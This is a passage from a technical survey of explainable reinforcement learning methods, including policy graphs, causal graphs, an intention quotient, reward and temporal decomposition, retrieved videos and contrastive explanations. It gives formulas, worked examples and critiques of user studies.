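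Next, the observer proposes some desires. A desire consists of a set of situations and an action that would fulfil it there. For "deliver soup", the agent must be facing the service counter with soup in hand, and the action is to interact with the counter. The program works backwards from those situations to find how likely the agent is to fulfil the desire from anywhere else:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

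Each *p* is a path from the situation *s* to one in which the agent could fulfil the desire *d*, *P*(*p*) is the probability that the agent follows that path, and *a*<sub>d</sub> is the action that fulfils the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this probability the agent's intention, and count it only if it reaches a commitment threshold that the user sets.

The graph can then be used to answer three questions. In the example below, the agent is standing at a pot of finished soup, holding a dish.

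| Question | How the program finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do you intend to do? | List every desire above the threshold | Deliver soup (probability 0.82) |
| How do you plan to do it? | Keep moving to the next situation with the highest probability of success | Take the soup, go right, go down, hand it over |
| Why this action? | Calculate how much the action changes the probability of success | Taking the soup should raise it by 0.01 |

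The last answer is surprisingly weak, since the agent must pick up the soup before delivering it. The 0.82 is calculated on the assumption that the agent will do what it usually does, so doing the usual thing hardly changes it. For an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation, the expected increase is exactly zero. The program's "why" answer therefore assigns the least importance to the steps the agent takes most reliably, and the "how" answer explains those steps better.

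With a high commitment threshold, the program rarely names an intention but is usually right when it does. Lowering the threshold explains more of the behaviour, but the agent fails to fulfil more of the named intentions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define interpretability as the share of time in which the agent has at least one named intention, and reliability as the probability that it fulfils an intention once the program has named it. At a threshold of 0.5, one agent in a kitchen divided between the two cooks had a named intention 77 per cent of the time and a 91 per cent chance of fulfilling it. In a cramped shared kitchen, reliability was again very high, but agents that specialised in delivering soup had a named intention only about 15 per cent of the time.

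A low score can have several causes. Some agents in the divided kitchen never showed any of the proposed desires because they couldn't reach the pots or the service counter. Their job was to pass onions and dishes across, which nobody had listed as a desire. In another layout, one agent failed to get into a position to fulfil any desire. Its team scored reasonably well, but its partner was doing all the work.

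The gaps, when an agent has no named intention, often reveal problems that a developer could act on. In one recorded game, an agent had no named intention between about steps 200 and 280 because both pots were full and it was waiting for a plate that its partner did not pass. Later it stood beside the service counter holding soup but failed to deliver it, apparently because there was an onion on the counter in front of it. This situation had never come up in the recordings.

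All of this depends on how someone chose to describe the situations, which is a form of builder's annotation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded only for driving on at a green light, which rarely happens. A description that groups green with yellow makes the agent look more predictable than one that groups yellow with red, so a user who chose the description by predictability alone would hide the one situation in which the agent earns a reward. The method also needs a fairly small set of situations, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave chess and tasks with image input to future work.

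### Explaining an action by what it makes possible

Policy graphs show where an agent tends to end up, but they don't separate what an action causes from what merely follows it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain an agent's goals with an action influence model, a diagram of causal links between quantities in a game, each tied to an action. In *StarCraft II*, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, more depots allow more soldiers, and more soldiers destroy more enemy units and buildings, which earns the agent its reward.

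The researchers draw the arrows from causes to effects by hand. During training, the program learns an equation for each effect, such as how much the number of depots rises when the agent builds one. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and includes only the first and last links, to avoid overwhelming the reader. When a user asks why the agent built a depot and not a barracks, the program's answer is that more depots are desirable and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It mentions depots because there was one at the time and the model's optimal number was three.

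In a study with 120 participants, people who received these explanations predicted the agent's next action more accurately than people who received either of two simpler kinds, and they were more satisfied. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this by examining how people explain such agents. Thirty participants watched *StarCraft II* agents and wrote 240 explanations in total. They referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the game, then to time, usually to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could then train soldiers.

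Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. Likewise, the agent needs barracks to train the soldiers that win the battle. The study's design weakens its evidence, though, because participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action. This may well have made them think about the future more than they otherwise would.

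The 2020 paper also identifies a faithfulness problem in the earlier method. The learned equations describe the game, so they can show that an action was good without showing that the agent chose it for that reason. The new version therefore fits a small decision tree to the agent's choices and mentions only quantities that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. A separate neural network predicts the later action that the current one enables. For example, the explanation might be that the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and does so to enable an attack, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

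The tree only approximates the agent. It predicted the agent's action 97 per cent of the time in *StarCraft II* but only 68 per cent of the time for a simulated walking robot.

Ninety people then tried the new explanations in three scenarios. When they had to work with the agent on a building task, they answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent with the older causal explanations and 46 per cent with no explanation. In a battle and a rescue mission, the new explanations did better than no explanation, but their lead over the older ones was not statistically significant. It makes sense that knowing the agent's move after its next one helps most when you have to prepare for it. But the questions also differed. In the building task, participants had to say what they themselves would do next, while in the other two scenarios they had to say what the agent would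 do.

Both methods need a person to draw the graph, which Saulières identifies as the shortcoming of this line of work. Madumal and colleagues argue that saying which quantity affects which is much easier than modelling a whole game, and that data can test the arrows. That is reasonable for nine quantities and four actions, but the 2020 paper acknowledges that drawing the graph may become infeasible in larger tasks.

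### Learning the graph from recorded play

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) uses statistical tests to find the arrows, so no one has to draw them. Those tests become very slow as the number of quantities grows. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) offers a faster method. It also drops the link between arrows and single actions, a link that makes little sense in a game where one player moves many units at once.

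The main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. Experts first choose the features, which are mostly counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. The program then replays recorded games and, for each pair of features, trains a statistical model to predict how the second feature will change, given the first and all the others. It compares the prediction when the first feature is high with the prediction when it is average. If at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated differences fall on the same side of zero, the program draws an arrow.

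The method produces a global graph of all the recorded games and a local graph of a particular moment, with a number on each arrow. In one local graph, blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which lead to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later in the game, a blue ranged unit from the new barracks did destroy a red heavy unit.

On the smaller version of MicroRTS, the local graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a decision tree. The program built the global graph in half a second, while two older methods took 7 and 21 seconds. In cart-pole, the decision tree did better. These tests included only moments when the graph had an arrow pointing to the action, so they do not show how well the method works at other times.

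Eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years then tried it over video calls. After a lesson on the game and on causality, they watched a recorded game, wrote down the causal links they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions with and without the local graph. Without it, they could look back at earlier states and see scores for the importance of each feature. They got all 8 answers right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. They rated the local graphs 4.63 out of 5 on average for helping them understand the agent.

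Zhang and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, and the questions are another reason for caution. One of the two published example questions is which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Someone with the graph can answer by following an arrow, so a correct answer may show only that the person can read the graph. Even reading the graph took some practice. One expert was puzzled by two arrows showing that blue heavy and blue ranged units each reduce the other, until the experimenter helped the expert see this as a trade-off in production. Both arrows disappear from the global graph at the strictest threshold.

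*CausalXRL* still requires annotation from the builder, who no longer draws the arrows in the causal graph but must choose which variables they can connect. The method also assumes that these variables include every important cause, but a list of unit counts leaves out the units' positions.

The MicroRTS graphs also show what the agent wants less clearly than Madumal and colleagues' diagrams, whose chains end in rewards. The MicroRTS graphs consist of unit counts, and an arrow from barracks to ranged units partly reflects the rules of the game, which would hold whatever the agent's goal was. Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs model the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. A reader who concludes that the agent built the barracks in order to stop the heavy units is inferring a purpose that the graphs do not show.

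### When observers see intentions that are not there

People readily infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, warns that they may reach the wrong conclusion by treating the agent like a person, when it may have learned in a very different way. The policy graphs are meant to make these inferences testable. An observer may propose any desire, but has to check it against thousands of recorded steps.

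A high probability of reaching a goal is weak evidence that an agent is aiming at it if the agent would have got there anyway. A test of the policy graph on an agent that moves at random illustrates this. The graph attributed an intention to the agent in fewer than 0.1 per cent of steps in the cramped kitchen, which is reassuring. But in those steps the agent usually did fulfil the "intention", because almost anything it did from there would eventually lead to the goal.

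Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, deal with this by comparing the agent with others that could have been in its place. Their question is whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian behaved as if it meant to. Using a model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision: for the car's actual policy (*P*<sub>π</sub>), for the policy most likely to cause one (*P*<sub>max</sub>) and for the policy least likely to (*P*<sub>min</sub>). From these it derives two numbers:

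$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_{\pi} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The scope of agency, σ, measures how much the outcome depended on the car's driving. The intention quotient, ρ, ranges from 0, if the car did its best to avoid the collision, to 1, if it did its best to cause it.

Suppose the safest policy would have hit the pedestrian with a probability of 0.05, the most dangerous with 0.85, and this car with 0.75. Then σ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.875, which looks bad for the manufacturer. On sheet ice, the three probabilities might be 0.60, 0.64 and 0.63. ρ is still high, at 0.75, but it means very little because σ is only 0.04, so the car had almost no influence on the outcome. For a sequence of events, the method averages the values of ρ, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence. If the result is inconclusive, the program generates similar scenarios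 and tests those too. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the same two measures as a way to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

This measure improves on intuition and doesn't require access to the agent's reward function. It does require a good model of the environment, and someone has to choose the thresholds and decide which other policies make a fair comparison. For instance, a car that stops for no reason should not count as the safe alternative. The measure also uses the actual odds, while the agent acts on its own estimates. The badly trained blackjack agent was avoiding a danger it overestimated, and only its belief map showed this.

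The harder problem is that a high quotient does not single out one goal. Suppose a delivery robot takes the shortest road to its depot, and the road passes a bakery. The robot reaches the bakery every time, and other policies could have avoided it, so the quotient for "reach the bakery" is 1. The method can generate scenarios that would expose this mistake, such as one with the bakery on another street. But the examples Cano Córdoba and colleagues give for the collision are a slower car, a pedestrian who is visible earlier and a different road surface. None of these would distinguish a car aiming at the pedestrian from one aiming at something behind the pedestrian. To choose a scenario that would, someone must first think of the other goal.

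## What will happen after this action, and when?

A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow an action, but not where the reward comes from or when it arrives. Some methods recover these details by splitting the Q-value into parts. Others keep the Q-value whole and show what happened when the agent was last in a similar situation.

| Method | What the reader learns | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
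| Reward decomposition | How much each source of reward contributes | An environment that reports each source separately |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | How much reward the agent expects at each step | A retrained agent |
| Temporal Policy Decomposition | Which rewards or events to expect at each step | A choice of outcomes to predict, and experience from which to learn them |
| Retrieved videos | What followed in similar situations | A store of the agent's past behaviour |

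### Splitting the Q-value by source of reward

Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed reward decomposition in 2019. It relies on the fact that many reward functions are sums. The can-collecting robot, for example, earns 1 for each can and loses 3 for each rescue. As Towers explains in a review of the method, an agent can learn a separate Q-value for each source *c*, and these add up to the ordinary one:

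$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the robot's battery is low and it has learned these values:

| Action | Cans | Rescues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Recharge | 3.8 | −0.2 | 3.6 |

The parts show why recharging is slightly better, which the totals alone do not. The robot gives up 1.2 points' worth of cans to avoid 1.3 points' worth of rescues. An owner who thinks a rescue is only a minor nuisance can easily see from the table that the penalty of 3 is too high.

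Each part learns from its own rewards, but all the parts must assume the same future behaviour. When the program updates the value of cans, it must assume that the robot's next action will be the one with the highest total, even if another action would bring more cans. Otherwise the cans column would describe a robot that ignores its battery, and the columns would no longer add up to the Q-value. In a neural network, this means adding an output for each source of reward and minimising a separate error for each. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that this works in a lunar-landing game and in Atari games, and used the parts to compare two actions.

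The main obstacle is that the environment has to report the sources separately. Towers notes that few environments do, although support is growing. Someone who wrote the reward function can usually split it, but someone who has only the game's score may not be able to. Tsuchiya and colleagues (2023) split the Q-value by type of situation instead, for an agent that allocates resources in a power system. That doesn't require separate rewards, but a person has to sort the situations into types. Belief maps avoid the sorting by keeping every state separate, but need much more memory.

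Reward decomposition does not show when a reward will arrive. For a drone choosing between coins and a treasure chest, it shows which prize lies on which route, but not that the drone would collect the coins one by one.

### Splitting the Q-value by time

In Temporal Reward Decomposition, which Towers and colleagues introduced in 2024, the neural network produces a list of *N* + 1 numbers for each action in place of a single Q-value:

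$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\;\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+2}],\;\; \ldots,\;\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N}],\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1}\Big]\Big)$$

The first *N* numbers are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next *N* steps. The last number is the total discounted reward it expects after that. They add up to the Q-value, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the rewards depend on each other. So the agent can select an action as before, by adding up the list for each action and choosing the one with the highest total.

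The obvious way to train this network would be to add up the list and correct the total, as in ordinary Q-learning. Towers and colleagues tried this and found that the network didn't learn the right list. That makes sense, since countless lists have the same total and nothing in the correction favours the true one. They therefore gave every number its own target:

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^{*}) \;\text{ for } 1 \le i \le N-1, \qquad y_N = \gamma\big(q_{N-1}(s',a^{*}) + q_N(s',a^{*})\big)$$

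Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the state it has reached, and *a*\* is the action with the highest total there. A reward that is two steps away now will be one step away from the next state. The program therefore takes the list for the next state, discounts it, moves every number one place to the right and puts the actual reward in front. The last two numbers merge, so that nothing drops off the end. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average squared difference between the list and its targets:

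$$L = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(q_i(s,a) - y_i\big)^2$$

Suppose that *N* is 5 and the drone has just made its first move down. It earned nothing, but it will collect a coin on each of its next four moves, so the list for its new state is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0, 0). Discounting and shifting this list gives the targets (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0) for the original decision. These targets add up to 3.52.

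A long forecast needs fewer outputs if each number covers several steps. Six groups of five steps, for example, cover the same 30 steps as 30 separate numbers. With two groups of two steps, the lower route becomes (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) and the upper route becomes (0, 0, 3.26). A reader can still see that the chest comes after the coins start, but can no longer tell the third move's coin from the fourth's.

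### What retraining costs

The retrained Atari agents of Towers and colleagues first learn from a million recorded steps of an existing agent's play. They then play the game themselves, with a penalty for departing from the choices of the existing agent, the teacher. Each training run took about seven hours on one graphics card, and the new agents processed about 10 per cent fewer steps per second than ordinary ones. Their final scores were slightly higher than the teachers':

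| Game | Teacher | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These figures suggest that splitting the Q-value does little harm to play, but they come from one training run per game, so they don't show that it improves play. In further tests, lists of 5 to 25 steps worked about equally well, which surprised the researchers, who had expected longer lists to need more training. For their explanations, they then used lists of 40 steps, longer than any in those tests.

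The new agents' Q-values were also close to the teachers'. But anyone who uses a new agent to explain the old one should check that both choose the same action in the situation being explained, especially if two actions have nearly equal Q-values.

### Reading the expected rewards

The simplest display is a bar chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, with the discount removed. On one Space Invaders screen, the chart has a peak every eight or nine steps. On a Breakout screen, the peaks are about 15 steps apart. Both patterns fit the games, in which the agent can hit an alien or break a brick only once every several steps.

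The height of a bar can also show how confident the agent is. If a step brings a reward of either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of getting the reward. In Space Invaders, the peaks at steps 6 and 15 are sharp, the next covers steps 23 and 24, and the one after that is spread from step 30 to step 40. The agent expects to keep hitting aliens but becomes less sure of when. In Ms. Pac-Man, it forecasts a reward about every three steps, and the peaks spread little before step 25. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the forecast is spread over a wide range of steps even for a reward about five steps away.

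Two bars of 0.5 at steps 23 and 24 could mean that the agent expects one reward but is unsure which step will bring it, or that it expects a reward at both steps or at neither. The chart looks the same in both cases because each bar is a separate average.

The chart's scale can mislead people who know the game. Agents of this type learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet and a ghost both count as 1, although a ghost is worth at least 20 times as many points. The chart accurately shows what the agent learned, but a player can't tell from the height of the bars whether the agent is chasing a ghost or eating pellets.

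Towers and colleagues also make a separate saliency map for each expected reward. In one Breakout example, the map for the next step highlights the ball, while the map for step 40 gives more weight to the bricks. That seems sensible, since the ball's current position is little help in predicting where it will be 40 steps later. But on a screen from late in the game, the ball was prominent in the map for step 40 and missing from the map for the next step, and the researchers could not explain why.

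The third display subtracts one action's expected rewards from another's. In Seaquest, firing now brings a reward sooner than doing nothing, which brings a similar reward shortly afterwards. The two forecasts then converge, so the choice affects when the reward arrives but has little effect in the long run.

These displays require technical knowledge, and Towers later added text summaries for people who lack it. The charts also show little when rewards are rare. If an agent earns its only reward after 200 steps, a chart of the next 40 shows only noise. Predicting 100 steps ahead might help, but Towers expects noise to make such a long chart hard to interpret.

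### Predicting events as well as rewards

People often want to know about events that bring no reward, such as when a taxi will pick up its passenger. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025) let the user choose what to predict. The user supplies an outcome function *o*, which assigns a number to each state and action. It can be the reward, or it can be 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected future outcome at step *h* is

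$$F_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,o(S_{t+h},A_{t+h}) \;\big|\; S_t = s,\, A_t = a\,\big]$$

If *o* marks an event, this is the probability that the event happens exactly *h* steps from now, given that the agent takes action *a* and then follows its policy.

The program learns these numbers one step at a time. *F*₀ is just the outcome of the present action. For every later step, it uses a fixed-horizon update:

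$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow F_h(s,a) + \alpha\big(F_{h-1}(s',a') - F_h(s,a)\big)$$

The action *a′* is the policy's choice in the next state, and α is the learning rate. As in Temporal Reward Decomposition, an event *h* steps ahead of the current state is *h* − 1 steps ahead of the next state. There is no discount, so the estimates remain probabilities.

Suppose a taxi is one square away from its passenger, and each attempt to move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If an attempt fails, the taxi stays where it is and tries again. The outcome is that the taxi picks up the passenger.

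- At step 0, the taxi is moving, so the probability of a pick-up is 0.
- At step 1, it is 0.8, the chance that the first move succeeded.
- At step 2, it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because the first move must have failed and the second succeeded.
- At step 3, it is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032.

A passenger could read this as "probably on the next step, almost certainly within three". The Q-value would combine the same possibilities with the discount, the fare and everything that happens after the pick-up.

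Only the actions after the first one have to follow the policy, so the method can also learn what would happen after an action that the agent normally rejects, as long as the recorded data include enough examples of it. Each number builds on the one before it, starting from an outcome that the program observes directly. By contrast, an ordinary Q-value and the last number in Temporal Reward Decomposition are both learned partly from other Q-values that may be wrong.

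Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on the taxi game with a horizon of 30 steps and found that its predictions were accurate. The predictions clarified what route the agent would take after a given action. They also showed what made up the agent's total reward, which can help a designer adjust the reward function. In the usual version of the game, each move subtracts 1 point and a delivery adds 20. A designer who tracks moves and deliveries as separate outcomes can see how many moves the agent expects to make before the delivery. Tracking each outcome requires 90,000 numbers, a hundredth of what a full set of belief maps requires for the same game.

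Tracking the sources of reward separately in this way extends reward decomposition over time. Towers suggests a similar extension for Temporal Reward Decomposition, with one output for each combination of source and step. The drone's timeline would then show coins and treasure in different colours.

The two temporal methods can disagree. Temporal Reward Decomposition shows the list of expected rewards that the agent adds up to choose an action, so any overconfidence in the agent also appears in the list. Temporal Policy Decomposition separately learns what tends to happen when the agent follows its policy. If it learns well, it can predict a crash that the agent's own estimates miss. A developer investigating why the agent took a bad action needs the agent's own list, while a passenger deciding whether to get out needs the more accurate forecast.

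### How much lies beyond the horizon

Both methods look a limited number of steps ahead. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards from step *H* onwards can add up to at most

$$\sum_{k=H}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} = \frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible Q-value is 1/(1 − γ), so the share that may lie beyond the horizon is γ to the power of *H*. It depends heavily on the discount factor:

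| Discount factor | Largest possible Q-value | Most that can lie beyond 40 steps | Steps needed to reduce this to 1 per cent of the largest Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.6 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67 | 459 |

A 40-step forecast covers almost all the weight an agent gives to future rewards if its discount factor is 0.9, but may leave out two-thirds of it if the discount factor is 0.99. The Atari agents of Towers and colleagues have a discount factor of 0.99 and 40-step forecasts. If such an agent is expected to keep shooting aliens at the same rate indefinitely, the bars in its chart account for only about a third of its Q-value.

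Temporal Reward Decomposition adds up the reward expected after the individually listed steps and keeps this remainder as the last number on the list, so the total stays correct. Readers can see how much of the total the bars leave out only if the chart also displays that number. The published charts show only the 40 individual steps. If two actions have the same bars but different remainders, these charts don't show why the agent prefers one of them.

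Temporal Policy Decomposition leaves out the remainder, and the formula above gives the size of the possible error. A user who also has an accurate Q-value can recover the remainder by subtracting the discounted sum of the predicted rewards from the Q-value. This gives the total of the later rewards, but not their timing.

The formula describes the worst case, and many tasks end in far fewer steps. In the usual taxi game, a competent agent delivers its passenger in fewer than 30 moves, so a horizon of 30 covers the whole trip. An agent that controls a power station may run indefinitely, in which case grouping steps is better than adding outputs. Forty-six groups of ten steps would be enough for a discount factor of 0.99, but Towers and colleagues tested groups of at most six steps.

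### Finding out what happened last time

A person who has watched an agent for a while can often guess what it will do next by remembering similar situations. Towers based three kinds of video explanation on this idea. They require a store of past behaviour but no access to the rewards. His store held 60,000 screens, each with the action the agent took.

The dataset similarity explanation compares the present screen with every stored screen. It compares the activity inside the agent's neural network, because comparing pixels would give too much weight to details that don't matter. The program condenses this activity into a few numbers and finds the stored screen whose numbers are closest. It then plays the 50 steps that followed that screen as a five-second video. To show that the future can vary, it rules out all screens within 50 steps of the first match, finds a second match and plays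 what followed that one too.

This depends on the agent behaving similarly in similar situations. Towers argues that it should, as long as it has stopped learning. But the search matches only the screen, not the action. If the agent has just moved left, the closest match may be an occasion when it moved right, and the video would show the consequences of the wrong action. Restricting the search to occasions with the same action would fix this but leave fewer matches. Rare situations are also a problem, because the closest match in the store may not be close, and viewers couldn't tell this from a smooth video.

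A fixed five seconds can be too short for some purposes and too long for others, so the skill explanation divides the agent's past behaviour into skills. A skill is a recurring stretch of behaviour with a common aim, such as moving left to meet the ball in Breakout. The explanation identifies the agent's current skill and plays a complete earlier example of it, so the video can include what led up to the situation as well as what followed.

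The plan explanation adds a caption describing the agent's current skill. It is based on a network of skills that gives the probability of one skill following another. In principle, viewers could also learn what the agent is likely to do next, but the captions described only the current skill because the program for recognising skills could not predict the next one.

It isn't clear that the program found real skills. Towers checked them by measuring how similar two examples' action sequences were, on a scale from 0 to 1. When he labelled three skills in Breakout by hand, examples of the same skill scored 0.49 to 0.56 and examples of different skills scored 0.33 to 0.41. For the four skills that the program found, examples of the same skill averaged 0.60, lower than the 0.64 for examples of different skills. Some of the program's skills lasted for a single action and others for hundreds, so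 Towers had to cut the videos short. This is a serious weakness for the plan explanation, since nobody can write an accurate caption for a group of clips that don't share an aim.

### What students thought of the videos

Towers showed the videos to 26 student volunteers, along with two kinds of saliency map, Grad-CAM and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. He took the examples from Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using the screens on which the agent's Q-values differed most between actions to avoid picking flattering ones by hand. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether they understood the agent, whether they could predict its next action, and whether the explanation was detailed enough and satisfying. They also chose the better explanation in each of several pairs.

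| Explanation | Average rating | How often students preferred it to a saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4.0 | 100% |
| Dataset similarity | 3.5 | 63% |
| Skill | 3.3 | 87% |
| Saliency maps | 2.5 | n/a |

On average, students preferred the videos to the saliency maps 83.3 per cent of the time. The introduction to the thesis gives 80.7 per cent, but the individual comparisons in the results chapter support the higher figure.

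Each percentage in those comparisons may come from as few as six answers, because every one is a multiple of one sixth, rounded to 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100 per cent. Twenty-six people could not produce 17 per cent, because four of them would be 15 per cent and five would be 19. Having so few answers could also explain why the skill videos had a lower average rating than the dataset similarity videos but beat the saliency maps more often.

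The plan and skill explanations differ only in the captions, which appear to have mattered. Students preferred the plan videos to the dataset similarity videos 67 per cent of the time. They preferred the skill videos to the dataset similarity videos only 17 per cent of the time, with most expressing no preference. The dataset similarity videos also had the least consistent ratings, as one would expect if some retrieved clips matched the situation well and others didn't.

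Few of the students knew Seaquest, while most had played the other two games. On Seaquest, ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.25 for the saliency maps, by 0.15 for dataset similarity and by 0.1 for the plan videos, and rose by 0.25 for the skill videos. Towers suggests that videos may therefore work equally well for people who don't know the game. The differences are too small to show much, particularly since the games differ in other ways.

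The students were enthusiastic about the captions even though the skills they described were poor. Towers suggests that people may like seeing the future so much that they overlook the flaws. He also points out that the survey asked only for opinions, so a student could agree that a video made the next action predictable without having to predict one. For this reason, he gave the 100 participants in his next survey a task with right and wrong answers.

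## Why did the agent not do something else?

A prediction of an action's outcome explains the agent's choice only if the reader also knows what another action would have led to. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks why a vehicle took road A. Knowing that any other route would have taken longer answers the question, while the travel time on road A alone doesn't.

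Questions of the form "why this and not that?" are contrastive. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Tim Miller's review of how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), counts contrast among the most important findings for explainable AI. People often leave the foil unstated because it is what they expected to happen.

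The right answer depends on the foil. In one of the review's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is a reason to do either. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, which Rachum and colleagues also cite, an answer must include something that differs between fact and foil. It can leave out everything they share, which makes it easier to give than a complete explanation.

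Some scholars deny that every why-question has a foil, and hold that a plain "why did this happen?" asks for an unbroken chain of causes. People also ask "why" fairly rarely. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), only 10 per cent of participants' questions about a game were "why" or "why not", while over 70 per cent were about what was happening. *How the Experts Do It* (2017) found that professional *StarCraft* commentators explained why in 27 of 1,024 remarks, perhaps because doing so takes the extra effort of connecting two moments in time. Contrastive explanations are probably more useful when an agent surprises someone than as a running commentary.

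### From a forecast to an answer

Any method that predicts the outcome of an action can answer a contrastive question if it can also make the prediction for the foil. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest subtracting one set of expected future outcomes from the other. Take the taxi that is one square from its passenger and whose moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. A user asks why it moved now and didn't wait for one step. The probabilities of a pick-up at each step are:

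| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move now (fact) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Wait, then move (foil) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0 | +0.8 | −0.64 | −0.128 |

Waiting would delay the pick-up by a step and change little else, since the chance of a pick-up by step 3 is 99 per cent in one case and 96 per cent in the other.

Most existing techniques choose as the foil the closest alternative that would change the system's decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should instead reflect what the user was thinking, because the explanation is meant to correct a gap in the user's reasoning. Choosing such a foil is easy if the user can state it.

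### Asking about a whole course of action

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let users ask about several moves at once. In their example, an agent has to cross a small grid from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right, avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up.

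The agent works with coordinates and numerical rewards, which mean little to most users. So the builder chooses concepts such as "next to a wall" and "in the forest", and trains a classifier to recognise each one. The builder also labels outcomes, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap, as good or bad. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so these concepts and labels don't affect its behaviour.

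Next, the program turns the user's question into a foil policy:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

*Q*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's learned Q-value, and *Q*<sub>I</sub> is a bonus for the actions the user proposed. The agent then chooses by *Q*<sub>f</sub> in its usual way. A weight reduces the bonus as the agent gets further from the state the question was about:

$$w = e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

Here *d* is the distance from that state, and σ sets how quickly the bonus fades. Suppose the agent values going up at 6 and going right at 4. A bonus of 3 raises the value of going right to 7, so the agent goes right, as the user proposed. At a distance of σ, the weight is 0.37, so the bonus is 1.1. If the learned values are the same there, going right is worth 5.1 and the agent goes up, as it would without the bonus.

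The published formula for the bonus doesn't always make the agent follow the user's proposal. It uses the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, which is zero whenever the rewards are equal, as they are for most moves in this grid. To change the agent's choice, the bonus has to exceed the difference between the actions' Q-values, as it does in the example above.

The program then simulates both policies with a model of the environment, taking the most probable next state at each step. It translates the two paths into concepts and outcomes and compares the lists. If the agent's path includes a wall, the forest and the goal, and the foil path includes a wall and the monster, the program can leave out the wall because both paths include it. Van der Waa and colleagues offer two ways to report the differences. The first lists only what is unique to the agent's path, which is the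 forest and the goal, but this omits the monster, the reason for the detour. The second lists what is unique to either path, so it also includes the monster.

The researchers showed 82 participants pairs of example explanations for this grid and asked which helped more. Participants preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of its next action, and they preferred ample information. The researchers caution that the grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. The preference for ample information weakens the case for contrastive explanations, whose main advantage is that they can leave information out. But the study recorded only preferences, so it doesn't show which explanations people understood best.

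Ruggeri and colleagues name two limits of the method. It needs a model of the environment, and it relies on the single most likely trajectory. If each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time, ten in a row succeed only 35 per cent of the time. The explanation ignores the other outcomes, so it can make a path right beside a trap look safe.

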